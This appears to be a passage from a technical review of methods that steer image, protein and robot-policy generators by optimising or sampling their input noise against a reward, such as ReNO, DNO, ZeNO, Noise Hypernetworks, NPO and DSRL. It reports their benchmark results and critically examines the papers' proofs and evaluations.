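The ReNO researchers also ran user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 1,000 longer and more artistic prompts. SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons against plain SD-Turbo and more than 60% against SDXL, a larger model running fifty steps. HyperSDXL with ReNO won 54% against the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. People preferred the ReNO images more strongly for their looks than for their faithfulness to the prompt, a difference the benchmarks would not have revealed. The researchers warn that such studies can be noisy.

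On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, ReNO takes 20 seconds and 15 GB of memory to produce an image with SD-Turbo, and 50 seconds and 39 GB with HyperSDXL. Even when limited to about 7 seconds, the time SDXL needs for fifty steps, SD-Turbo with ReNO beat SDXL at matching attributes to objects. With CLIP score as the only reward, ReNO raised that score four times as much in 10 seconds as DOODL did in 20 minutes, though the two methods used different generators from the same family.

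All these comparisons date from 2024. On GenEval, FLUX-schnell with ReNO beat its strongest rivals, FLUX-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 (both 0.68) and DALL-E 3 (0.67), but we can't infer from this how it would compare with the image models of late 2026. The gains over the same generator without search are more likely to remain informative, although a stronger generator leaves less to correct. In the table, the two generators with the highest initial GenEval scores gained the least, 0.08 and 0.09.

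### Optimising the noise of every step

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, kept the fifty-step sampler and enlarged the latent. Their method, DNO, uses a stochastic sampler and optimises the noise added at every step as well as the starting noise. In the notation used earlier for DDIM, a step of this sampler is

x_s = √ᾱ_s x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s − σ²) ε̂ + σξ,

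where ξ is the fresh noise and σ its strength. Setting σ = 0 gives DDIM. With σ above zero, the sampler can still reproduce a DDIM step, provided that

ξ = [√(1 − ᾱ_s) − √(1 − ᾱ_s − σ²)] ε̂ / σ.

DNO can therefore make any image that DDIM can, by using the same starting noise and these particular values of ξ. So the highest reward over all the noises is at least as high as the highest reward over the starting noise alone.

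The guarantee covers the best possible latents, which gradient ascent may not find. It also doesn't require the latents to be plausible. If 1 − ᾱ_s = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1, for example, the ξ needed to copy DDIM is only about a quarter as long as ε̂, which makes it much shorter than a typical Gaussian draw. A search that must keep every step's noise typical might therefore be unable to copy DDIM, and the inequality would no longer follow. In practice, Tang and colleagues found that the reward rose considerably faster when they optimised all the noises, which they attribute to finer control over the image.

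They also prove that gradient steps improve the average reward. The proof assumes that the reward, as a function of the latent, is L-smooth: for any two latents z and z′, the gradients differ by at most L‖z − z′‖. Write R(z) for r(f(z)). Smoothness limits how far R can fall below its straight-line approximation:

R(z′) ≥ R(z) + ∇R(z)·(z′ − z) − (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Taking a gradient step, z′ = z + ℓ∇R(z), gives

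R(z′) ≥ R(z) + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) ‖∇R(z)‖².

The last term is never negative if the step size ℓ is below 2/L. Averaging over all starting latents gives the theorem that a small enough gradient step never lowers the expected reward. The inequality also holds for each latent separately, so the proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states.

Tang and colleagues defend the smoothness assumption by citing observations that diffusion models map noise to images smoothly. The assumption fails for the three-output generator of the previous section, whose reward jumps at the cut-offs. Nobody knows the smoothness constant L for a real generator, so the theorem gives no usable step size. The theorem also covers only plain gradient ascent, whereas the experiments used Adam, which adapts the step size for each number in the latent.

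The theorem concerns only the proxy reward. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the reward is u·z, the gradient never changes, so L = 0 and steps of any size satisfy the theorem. The reward rises without limit while the latent moves further from anything the Gaussian would produce. DNO can fail this way on real images too. When the reward was brightness, an unconstrained search turned a black duck into a white one.

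Improvement stops when the gradient with respect to z is zero, which can happen in three ways. The output may have reached a peak or flat spot of the reward, or the generator may have stopped responding to changes in the latent, often at the edge of its range. The third possibility is that the generator can't make the changes that would increase the reward. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a reward for height and a generator whose outputs all lie on a horizontal line.

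On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO with a penalty on unlikely noise raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.75 in one minute, 7.20 in three and 8.59 in about five. Using 20 sampling steps instead of 50 shortened each round and raised the one-minute score to 6.77. The search needed 15 to 20 GB of memory. It was optimising this same aesthetic score, so these results measure how well it optimises rather than the quality of the pictures.

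### When the reward has no gradient

Some rewards return only a number, such as the size of an image file after JPEG compression, or a score from a model that can only be used through a company's online interface. The optimiser then has to estimate the gradient by trying small changes. Tang and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

The simplest method treats the generator and reward as one black box. It perturbs z at random, measures how the reward changes, and averages the perturbations, weighted by those changes. This discards useful information, because the generator itself is still differentiable.

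Their method Hybrid-1 estimates only the reward's gradient, by adding random noise μξ to the finished image:

H₁ = E[(r(x + μξ) − r(x)) ξ].

Backpropagation then carries H₁ through the generator to z. The trouble is that x + μξ is a grainy picture of a kind the reward model may never have seen, so its score may mean little. Hybrid-2 perturbs the latent instead, and so shows the reward only images that the generator has made:

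H₂ = E[(r(f(z + μξ)) − r(x)) (f(z + μξ) − x)].

Tang and colleagues describe H₂ as approximately proportional to the reward's gradient, but a first-order expansion gives a slightly different result. For small μ, f(z + μξ) − x is about μJξ, so H₂ is about μ²JJᵀ∇_x r(x). The matrix JJᵀ, which also appears in the D-Flow analysis, gives more weight to changes in x that small changes in z can produce. After backpropagation, the update to z is μ²JᵀJ times the true latent gradient. This update can point in a somewhat different direction from the gradient, but to first order it does not lower the reward, because JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues.

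With equal time per update, Hybrid-2 was the fastest of the three on both JPEG size and the aesthetic score, even though the search couldn't use the aesthetic score's gradient. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic score, which would make sense if graininess confuses the model. Using the true gradient still took far fewer updates than using any of the estimates.

ZeNO, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, needs no gradient from the generator either. Each round has four steps:

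1. Make N proposals near the current latent, z⁽ⁿ⁾ = √(1 − β) z + √β ε⁽ⁿ⁾, where each ε⁽ⁿ⁾ is a fresh Gaussian draw.
2. Generate an output from each proposal, score it, and compute the mean reward r̄.
3. Average the draws, weighting each by how far its reward is above or below the mean: u = (1/N) Σ (r⁽ⁿ⁾ − r̄) ε⁽ⁿ⁾.
4. Replace z by √(1 − β) z + √β ε + ηu, with a new draw ε, and rescale it to length √d.

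Without the ηu term, the update in step 4 would be a random walk that leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. The experiments used β = 0.01, η = 1.5 and N = 16, so 200 rounds required 3,200 calls to the generator.

The average u points towards higher reward because draws that raise the reward get positive weights and draws that lower it get negative ones. Its expected value is close to √β times the gradient of the reward, smoothed over the neighbourhood of z. The smoothing lets ZeNO cross some jumps in the reward that ordinary gradient ascent cannot. In the three-output example, with z = 1.2, the output is A and the gradient is zero, but about one proposal in five passes the cut-off at 1.28 and receives B's higher reward. From z = 0, practically no proposal reaches the cut-off, so the search has no direction to follow until its random steps bring it closer.

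Kim and colleagues derive the method from path-integral control, a theory of how best to push a random process towards a goal. The theory takes an average in which each draw is weighted by exp(r/λ), where λ sets how strongly pushing is penalised. This average is unreliable with few proposals, so they use the linear weights of step 3 instead. They prove that this substitution introduces only a small error when the reward is bounded and λ is large. The linear weights also gave much higher rewards in their tests.

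The exponential weights provide the link to the tilted distribution. With exact weights and a small β, each update is a step of Langevin dynamics, which combines a gradient step on a log-density with random noise and, over a long enough run, draws samples from that density. Here the density is

N(z; 0, I) exp(κV(z)), with κ = 2η/β,

where V(z) is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/λ) over the proposals around z. As β shrinks with κ fixed, V(z) approaches r(f(z))/λ, and the density becomes the tilted latent distribution q* with α = λ/κ.

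The algorithm used in practice is only loosely a sampler of that kind. Its weights are linear and come from sixteen noisy evaluations, and the reported result is the best latent visited rather than the last. Two hundred rounds are also too few to make the final latent independent of the first. Even with no reward, the two would have a correlation of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The tilt is also strong, since matching the average push in step 4 to a Langevin step gives 1/α = 2η/√β, or about 30 with the published settings. Venkatraman and colleagues used the same value for their sampler, though with a different reward.

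In a two-dimensional test, ZeNO's outputs closely matched the tilted distribution. Kim and colleagues built a generator with three clusters of outputs, which have shares of 14%, 67% and 19% under the tilted distribution. ZeNO produced 14%, 70% and 16%. Gradient updates of the same size produced 41%, 38% and 20%, because they tended to push latents towards whichever cluster was nearby.

On images, ZeNO roughly matched or beat two gradient-based methods, Ψ-Sampler and ORIGEN, with the same number of generator calls and no backpropagation. With SDXL-Turbo, it reached a PickScore of 23.43, compared with 23.35 for Ψ-Sampler and 21.50 for ORIGEN. A random walk without the reward term reached 21.65, slightly more than ORIGEN, so having the exact gradient did not guarantee a better search.

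Kim and colleagues also used GenEval's detector as a reward, which no gradient method can do. With a one-step generator called DMD2, the counting score rose from 0.16 to 0.95. This score isn't comparable with ReNO's GenEval results, because here the detector both guided the search and scored the images. On object positions, best-of-n selection with the same number of generator calls did better than ZeNO, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the search's dependence on its starting point.

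ZeNO's protein experiment is the best argument for doing without gradients. One program designs an amino-acid sequence for a generated protein backbone, another predicts how that sequence would fold, and the reward measures how far the predicted fold is from the original backbone. A backbone counts as designable if the difference is under 2 ångströms. For the larger of two one-step generators, ZeNO raised the designable share from 14% to 32%. A measure of diversity based on clusters of similar structures improved from 0.60 to 0.85, while the average similarity between pairs of structures rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35. However, the search optimised the same quantity that defines designability, and the folds were predicted by computer rather than confirmed in a laboratory.

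### Several starting points

The result of a gradient search depends on the latent it starts from. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) shows ReNO searches in which a requested blue book or computer mouse never appears, however long the optimisation continues. To address this, the method draws five latents, runs 50 gradient steps from each and keeps the image with the highest reward. The paper reports little further gain beyond about five starting points or 50 steps.

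They also changed the rewards, choosing HPS, ImageReward and two scores based on a vision model's answers to questions about the image, after comparing twelve automatic scores with human ratings. CLIP score, one of ReNO's four rewards, was not among the three best in any category. They clip each reward's gradient separately so that no reward can dominate the update.

In a human study with 200 prompts, raters judged how completely each image matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They call the method with a single starting point CARINO.

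| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ReNO | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CARINO, one start | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CARINOX, five starts | 0.75 | 0.79 |

CARINO differs from ReNO in its new rewards and separate clipping. CARINOX adds extra starting points, which increase the search's computation about fivefold. In the human ratings, the extra starting points helped at least as much as the other changes. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the earlier benchmark, they helped less than the other changes. With SD-Turbo, the mean score rose from 0.515 for ReNO to 0.554 for CARINO and 0.573 for CARINOX.

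The benchmark may overstate the benefit of the new rewards, because it checks colours, shapes and textures by asking a vision model questions, much as two of the rewards do. When Kasaei and colleagues optimised one of those two alone instead of all four rewards together, the shape score rose from 0.73 to 0.81, but the scores for counting and spatial relations fell. The human ratings are therefore better evidence that the images improved.

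## Learning a distribution over latents

Markov chain Monte Carlo and latent samplers aim to draw latents from q*, the tilted latent distribution. Even many searches from different starting points do not produce latents in the proportions of q*.

### Markov chains in latent space

Che and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo on GANs, whose latents are short. The method needs only the unnormalised density R(z) = N(z; 0, I) exp(r(f(z))/α), so nobody has to compute Z. Its simplest form, random-walk Metropolis, repeats three operations:

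1. Propose a new latent z′ = z + sξ, where ξ is a fresh Gaussian draw and s is the step size.
2. Generate f(z′) and compute its reward.
3. Move to z′ with probability min(1, R(z′)/R(z)). Otherwise stay at z and count it again.

If the latents already follow q*, moves from z to z′ and from z′ to z are equally common, so the distribution stays the same. A chain that starts from another distribution eventually approaches q*, but this can take a very long time in high dimensions.

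This problem occurs even when the reward is constant. Adding noise with standard deviation s to a latent of d numbers raises its squared length by about s²d, which lowers its Gaussian density. With d = 65,536 and s = 0.01, the chain accepts about 20% of proposals and needs roughly 50,000 steps to move each number by one standard deviation of the Gaussian. With s = 0.1, it accepts almost none.

Langevin proposals use the gradient of log R to pick a better direction:

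z′ = z + (ε/2) ∇log R(z) + √ε ξ.

The gradient contains a term −z that partly offsets the lengthening. Even so, *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) explains that the step size ε must shrink in proportion to d^(−1/3) to keep the acceptance rate reasonable. Omitting the acceptance test allows larger steps, but the chain then converges to a slightly wrong distribution.

Their remedy is the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method, which mathematicians developed for sampling whole functions, where d is in effect infinite. Its proposal shrinks the old latent before adding noise:

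z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ξ.

If z is a standard Gaussian vector, so is z′. The Gaussian factors then cancel in the acceptance test, leaving

min(1, exp((r(f(z′)) − r(f(z)))/α)).

The dimension no longer appears, and with a constant reward the chain accepts every proposal. ZeNO, the gradient-free search described earlier, makes its proposals in the same way. The Langevin version, pCNL, adds the reward's gradient:

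z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) (ξ + (√ε/2α) ∇r), with ρ = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4).

Its acceptance test includes a correction for the gradient term. Yoon and colleagues used ε = 0.5, so each proposal weights the old latent by 0.78 and the fresh noise by 0.63. They had to reduce ε to 0.05 for the ordinary Langevin chain to accept any proposals.

The method removes the difficulty caused by dimension, but not the one caused by a strong tilt. At 1/α = 30, the basic Crank–Nicolson chain accepts a proposal that lowers the reward by 0.2 only about once in 400 tries. If a low-reward gap separates two groups of good latents, the chain may stay in one group for a very long time.

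Yoon and colleagues tested pCNL on FLUX, whose latent has 65,536 numbers. They scored a one-step estimate of each image rather than the finished one, so their chains target an approximation of q*. The chains supplied only the starting latents for a particle method, which denoised a group of images in parallel and repeatedly copied the promising ones. The next table compares ways of choosing the starting latents using equal amounts of computation. The box and counting results come from detectors that the search did not use, but the aesthetic score was also the search's reward.

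| Source of starting latents | Overlap with requested boxes | Mean counting error | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws | 0.402 | 5.30 | 6.85 |
| Best of many Gaussian draws | 0.427 | 3.68 | 6.88 |
| Langevin chain with acceptance test | 0.401 | 3.58 | 6.91 |
| pCNL chain | 0.471 | 2.93 | 7.01 |

The pCNL chain did best on all three, but some of the differences are based on few images. Its images contained the right number of objects 32.5% of the time, against 27.5% for ordinary draws. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were 40 test images, so the counts were probably 13 and 11. The comparison also doesn't show whether the chains reached their target distribution, since a chain that only moved to better latents would also supply good starting points.

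### Outsourced diffusion sampling

A chain has to start again for every new batch of outputs. Venkatraman and colleagues instead trained a second diffusion model, whose outputs are latents for the frozen generator. This second model starts from a Gaussian vector y₀ and takes T small random steps, usually 25, to reach y_T. The generator then turns z = y_T into an image or a protein.

Diffusion models normally learn from examples of the distribution they should produce. No such examples exist here, because drawing from q* is the problem to be solved. It is easy to compute R(z) for any given latent, however, and the trajectory-balance loss needs nothing more. For a path τ = (y₀, y₁, …, y_T), the loss is

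L(τ) = [ log ( Z_φ p_F(τ) / ( R(y_T) p_B(τ | y_T) ) ) ]².

It has four ingredients:

- p_F(τ) is the probability density of the path under the sampler. Each step is Gaussian with a mean that the network predicts, so this is a product of simple densities.
- R(y_T) is the unnormalised target density of the latent at the end of the path. Computing it takes one run of the generator and one evaluation of the reward.
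- p_B(τ | y_T) is the density of the same path under a fixed process that starts at y_T and gradually turns it back into noise. Many paths can lead to one latent, and this term settles how much of the latent's probability each path should carry.
- Z_φ is a single learned number for each target distribution, which estimates Z.

If the loss is zero for every path, then Z_φ p_F(τ) = R(y_T) p_B(τ | y_T). Summing both sides over all paths that end at a latent z gives Z_φ times the sampler's density at z on the left and R(z) on the right, because the backward densities of those paths sum to one. The sampler's density is therefore R(z)/Z_φ, and since any density must sum to one, Z_φ equals Z. The sampler thus draws from q*, and by the identity proved earlier, the outputs follow p*.

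Training pushes the two sides towards each other. If a path is twice as probable as it should be, the loss is (log 2)² = 0.48, and the update makes the path less probable or lowers Z_φ. If it is half as probable as it should be, the loss is the same but the update is reversed. Training treats the path as fixed data, so the gradient passes through the sampler's densities and never through the generator or the reward.

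The paths can also come from any source, including earlier versions of the sampler. Venkatraman and colleagues reused old samples from a replay buffer, which helps when good latents are rare. For small images, they also started with a weak tilt and gradually strengthened it. The argument holds for a perfect sampler, but real training never brings the loss to zero, and a sampler with finitely many steps can only approximate the target.

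### Faces

StyleGAN3 and NVAE generate random faces and take no prompt. To steer them with text, Venkatraman and colleagues used ImageReward to score each face against a prompt such as "A bald man with a black beard". They tilted the distribution strongly toward high reward (1/α = 100). They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the CLIP vectors of 100 images.

| Generator | Source of latents | ImageReward | Diversity |
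|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Gaussian | −1.94 | 0.30 |
| NVAE | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| NVAE | Trained sampler | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| StyleGAN3 | Gaussian | −1.52 | 0.36 |
| StyleGAN3 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | −0.62 | 0.31 |
| StyleGAN3 | Trained sampler | 1.23 | 0.26 |

These are means over four prompts. Matching the prompts requires some loss of diversity, since bald men with black beards vary less than people in general. For "An old man", StyleGAN3's diversity fell only from 0.35 to 0.32.

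Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a Markov chain that gives the latent a random push and follows the slope of the log-density for several short steps before each acceptance test. The comparison probably understates how well such chains can perform. For StyleGAN3, each push lasted five steps of size 0.005. If the reward were constant and the pushes had unit variance, a latent would still have a correlation of about 0.73 with its starting point after the full 1,000 iterations. A strong tilt may well require steps this short, but results from chains that have barely moved don't measure how a converged chain would perform.

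The trained sampler's advantage was also less clear on CIFAR-10, where the reward was a classifier's log-probability for a requested class. With a flow generator, the chain had a higher reward than the sampler (−2.80 against −3.35), but the sampler's images were closer to real ones, with an FID of 34.3 against 46.7. (FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) A single chain would have needed about ten hours to supply 1,000 images. The sampler took five hours to train and can then produce images with little further computation.

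A one-step network can further reduce the compute needed for sampling. Venkatraman and colleagues trained one to imitate the finished sampler on the CIFAR-10 car class, and its FID was 33.9, compared with 38.7 for the original.

### Stable Diffusion 3

Averaged over four prompts, the sampler raised Stable Diffusion 3's ImageReward from 0.79 to 1.27, while diversity fell from 0.19 to 0.16. As a baseline, Venkatraman and colleagues adjusted the strength of classifier-free guidance, a standard setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. ImageReward reached only 0.84 with this method.

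The mean of 1.27 doesn't match the four prompts' individual rewards, which average 1.16. The last two prompts have identical rewards in the table for both the sampler and the baseline, so a copying error seems likely. The mean would be right if the fourth prompt's reward were 1.38. According to the printed figures, the sampler lowered that prompt's reward from 1.22 to 0.94.

Diversity fell by about a third for "A cat and a dog", from 0.14 to 0.09, but barely fell for the prompt about one human with a horse's face and another with a wolf's.

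The evidence that the images improved is weak, because ImageReward was both the training reward and the evaluation metric. Venkatraman and colleagues chose prompts that Stable Diffusion 3 handles poorly but ImageReward scores reliably. They concede that the approach would not suit most prompts, because the generator is usually better than the reward model. The experiment does show that a sampler can learn to raise a reward in a very large latent space without gradients from the generator or the reward model.

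### Protein structures

For proteins, Venkatraman and colleagues used a reward that counters FoldFlow 2's shortage of β-sheets. Let p_α, p_β and p_c be the shares of a protein's residues in helices, sheets and irregular coils, and let H be the entropy of these three shares. The log-reward is

log[ (p_α + 2p_β + 0.5p_c) / (1.2 − H) ] − 1.2.

A protein made entirely of helices scores −1.38, and one with equal shares of all three secondary structure types scores 1.24. Without the trained sampler, FoldFlow 2's proteins averaged −1.33, close to the all-helix score. The sampler raised the average to 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over three training runs. The average similarity between pairs of proteins hardly changed (0.448 before and 0.441 after), so the sampler was not repeating one successful structure.

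A random-walk chain reached −0.64 in twice the computing time, but it was a weak baseline because its step size was only 0.01. Even if it accepted every proposal, 1,000 steps would move each number by only about 0.3, and the numbers that set the residues' positions have a standard deviation of 10.

Training was unstable and the sampler sometimes collapsed, so Venkatraman and colleagues saved it every 100 iterations and evaluated the version with the highest reward. This selection biases the reported reward upward. They also set 1/α to 400. With that setting, a difference of 0.1 in log-reward changes relative probability by a factor of e⁴⁰, so the target is close to pure reward maximisation. Neither of their two measures shows whether a real chain of amino acids would fold into these structures.

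### Noise Hypernetworks

Eyring and colleagues designed their latent sampler for one-step generators and differentiable rewards. A network g looks at an ordinary latent and adds a correction, so the generator receives z + g(z). The network reuses the generator's own weights and adds small trainable matrices to them, a technique known as LoRA. It starts with g(z) = 0, so the first images are the generator's usual ones. Training then minimises

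E_{z∼N(0,I)}[ ½‖g(z)‖² − r(f(z + g(z))) ].

The squared length stands in for the KL divergence between the corrected latents and the Gaussian. If z + g(z) is an invertible function of z, the exact divergence is

E[ ½‖g(z)‖² + tr K − log|det(I + K)| ],

where K is the Jacobian of g at z. The trace, tr K, is the sum of the diagonal entries of K, and the determinant is the factor by which the correction stretches or squeezes volume around z. Computing the determinant for thousands of dimensions at every training step would be too slow, so Eyring and colleagues drop the last two terms. They prove that if g is L-Lipschitz with L < 1, meaning that g(z) and g(z′) never differ by more than L‖z − z′‖, the dropped terms amount to at most

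d(−log(1 − L) − L) nats.

They describe this error as negligible when L is small, but the bound is proportional to d, so L must be very small. SD-Turbo's latent has 16,384 dimensions, so the bound is about 88 nats at L = 0.1 and drops below one nat only when L is close to 0.01.

Simple corrections show how the approximation can fail. If g adds the same vector to every latent, K is zero and the penalty is exact. If g shrinks every latent by 10%, the penalty is 82 nats and the true divergence is 170, so the error reaches the bound. Smaller shrinkages reduce the penalty along with the error, so the true divergence remains about twice the penalty. If g rotates the latents, the penalty is positive because they move, but the true divergence is zero because the Gaussian is unchanged. If g sends every latent to the same point, the penalty is finite but the true divergence is infinite.

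Training limits how large the penalty can become. Since g = 0 has zero penalty, a correction is only worthwhile if it raises the average reward by more than the average penalty. With the reward weights from ReNO, the total reward varies by about 6.5 points over its usual range, so the penalty should stay below about 6.5 nats. The penalty for the 10% shrinkage would be far above this limit. For small corrections that are nearly linear in z, the true divergence is then at most about twice the penalty. A small correction that changes abruptly between neighbouring latents could have a much larger divergence, and training does not enforce L < 1.

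The condition L < 1 can also exclude the target. In the three-output example at α = 1, the increasing function that turns the Gaussian into q* stretches the latent space by a factor of about 4.3 just below the cut-off for C, so the correction has a slope of about 3.3 there, which is above the limit of 1. The method therefore has a sound target and a workable penalty, but the theorem gives little assurance that the trained network reaches that target or stays as close to the Gaussian as the penalty indicates.

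The experiments are more convincing. Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's four rewards and tested on GenEval, whose prompts were not in the training set. SANA-Sprint is a one-step generator with 600 million parameters.

| Generator | GenEval, plain | With hypernetwork | With ReNO | Seconds per image (plain, hypernetwork, ReNO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.2, 0.3, 20 |
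| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.2, 0.3, 30 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.7, 0.9, 40 |

The FLUX-schnell scores differ from those in the ReNO paper because the researchers used a different number format. On all three generators, the hypernetwork achieved about half of ReNO's improvement and added at most 0.2 seconds per image. On SD-Turbo, it beat ReNO at placing objects correctly relative to each other (0.14 against 0.11, from a baseline of 0.07), although both scores are low.

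The corrections also improved sampling with more steps. The hypernetwork trained with one-step SANA-Sprint raised the four-step score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the 32-step score from 0.71 to 0.72. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, the one-step score rose from 77.6 to 79.2. Eyring and colleagues attribute this modest gain to reward models that process only about the first 77 tokens of a prompt.

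The diversity test used 50 generated images for each of 553 prompts. The average similarity between images for the same prompt rose from 0.780 to 0.825, and the average perceptual distance fell from 0.608 to 0.592. The images became slightly more alike, but their diversity did not collapse.

In another experiment, they rewarded SANA-Sprint for redness, defined as the red channel minus the average of green and blue. The hypernetwork made images redder with little loss in ImageReward, which they used to check quality. Fine-tuning the generator on the same reward damaged the images. However, fine-tuning had no equivalent of the hypernetwork's penalty, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of working with latents from the benefit of having a penalty.

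### Noise Policy Optimization

Like outsourced diffusion sampling, Shin and colleagues' Noise Policy Optimization (NPO) needs only reward values, and like Noise Hypernetworks, it targets generators that take one or a few steps. Its sampler is a flow with velocity network v that carries a Gaussian draw at t = 1 to an improved latent at t = 0.

At the start of training, the flow uses a reference velocity v_ref that returns every latent to where it began, so the sampler produces ordinary Gaussian latents. Each training round then has five steps:

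1. Draw a batch of Gaussian vectors and run them through a slightly older copy of the flow to get latents z.
2. Generate an output from each latent, compute its reward, and subtract the batch average. Call the result δ.
3. Mix each latent with fresh noise at several random times t. With straight-line mixing, for example, z_t = (1 − t)z + tε, and the velocity along that line is u_t = ε − z.
4. Update the network v to reduce the loss below.
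5. Move the older copy a little towards the updated network.

The loss for one noisy mixture is

δ ρ̂ w(t) ‖v(z_t, t) − u_t‖² + λ ‖v(z_t, t) − v_ref(z_t, t)‖².

Without δ and ρ̂, the first term would be the ordinary training loss for a flow, which makes the flow more likely to produce the latents it trains on. Multiplying by δ strengthens this effect for latents with above-average rewards and reverses it for the rest. ρ̂ estimates how much more likely a latent is under the current flow than under the older copy. It shrinks as the latent becomes less likely under the current flow, so the loss stops pushing the flow away from latents it already rarely produces. w(t) sets how much each time counts. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the flow close to the reference.

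This design avoids computing the probability of a whole path. Sampling from a flow is deterministic, so its steps have no Gaussian densities to multiply. NPO instead uses the regression error, which it can compute from the final latent alone, as a rough guide to that latent's probability. This gives a weaker guarantee than trajectory balance, where zero loss implies the right distribution, at least in the limit of many steps. NPO replaces both the likelihood ratio and the KL divergence with approximations, so its fixed point need not be exactly q*. Shin and colleagues call their version of the ratio a heuristic.

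In experiments by Shin and colleagues, NPO learned faster than both outsourced diffusion sampling and a version of NPO that used path probabilities. It reached similar rewards with fewer reward evaluations on images, and higher rewards with the same number on proteins and text. The comparison with the path-probability version is more informative, because the two versions use the same kind of flow and differ mainly in how they estimate likelihoods.

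With SD-Turbo as the generator and an aesthetic score as the reward, NPO raised the average score from 6.09 to 6.46. With a five-step protein generator and the structure reward that Venkatraman and colleagues used, it raised the log-reward from −0.85 to 0.81. Drawing a latent and generating an output took 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as using the generator alone. Shin and colleagues suggest distilling the flow into a single step to reduce this time.

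The method in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* also trains a separate sampler from black-box rewards. Much like ZeNO, it learns from small random changes around each latent, but it stores what it learns in a network instead of estimating a new direction for every latent.

### Robot policies

In robotics, the reward can be the real outcome rather than a model's estimate of it. A diffusion policy is a generator that turns a latent and the robot's current observations into a short sequence of movements. It learns by imitating human demonstrations, and it often fails in unfamiliar surroundings. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduce DSRL in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. The method freezes the policy and trains a small network to choose its latents.

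The main difference from image generation is that movements have delayed consequences. A good grasp may earn no reward until the robot has put the object down. DSRL handles this by treating the frozen generator as part of the robot's environment. At each decision, the small network receives the situation s and outputs a latent z, the generator turns z into movements, and the robot carries them out. Training the network is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the actions are latents, so standard algorithms apply.

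One of them is soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network. A critic Q(s, z) predicts the total future reward after choosing z in situation s, and an actor π(z | s) chooses the latents. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a follow-up to DSRL, gives the equations. The critic learns to match

r + γ[ min Q(s′, z′) − α log π(z′ | s′) ],

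where s′ is the next situation, z′ is the latent the actor chooses there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The minimum is over two critics, which guards against overestimates. The actor minimises the average of α log π(z | s) − min Q(s, z).

For a fixed critic, the ideal actor would choose latents with a density proportional to exp(min Q(s, z)/α). This density resembles q* but lacks the Gaussian factor. The α term rewards the actor for being unpredictable, not for staying close to ordinary latents, so only the fixed range of the actor's outputs keeps it from choosing very unusual ones.

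A second version of DSRL uses the fact that many latents can lead to nearly the same movement. One critic learns the value of movements from experience. A second critic learns the value of latents by drawing Gaussian latents, generating the corresponding movements without executing them, and copying the first critic's values for those movements. On a simulated assembly task, this halved the experience needed. This version can also train on old recordings, which contain movements but no latents.

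Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that this version is naturally conservative because the generator turns any latent into a movement like those in its training data. But they also note that the movements match the demonstrations only when the latents are drawn from a Gaussian. A latent far from typical Gaussian draws may produce a movement that the demonstrators rarely or never made, and the critic for latents may score that latent inaccurately because it trains only on Gaussian draws.

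The real-robot results are strong for the amount of practice involved:

| Task | Frozen policy | With DSRL | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The cube policy had learned from only ten demonstrations, and a standard reinforcement-learning method with access to the same demonstrations never succeeded at the task. The toaster and spoon tasks used π₀, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. The improvements on the cube and toaster tasks are too large to put down to luck, but the difference on the spoon task could easily be chance.

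DSRL can also succeed where the frozen policy always fails. In one simulated task that involved manipulating several objects, training on recorded data raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. The frozen policy could evidently make each necessary movement but almost never made them all in the right order. On two other tasks, a large maze and a puzzle, DSRL's success rate stayed at 0%, while other methods trained on the same recordings reached 27% and 16%.

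## Best-of-n selection compared with guided search

Best-of-n selection is the simplest search over latents. It uses no gradient and draws its n samples independently at random. Guided searches such as ReNO and ZeNO use earlier results to choose which latents to try next. In several direct comparisons, best-of-n selection does just as well as guided search, even though using earlier results should be a large advantage.

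### The cost of selection in nats

Selection moves the outputs away from the generator's own distribution, and a simple formula gives the distance. Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward, and let u be the fraction of ordinary outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has u below t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ, so its density is nu^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

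D_KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

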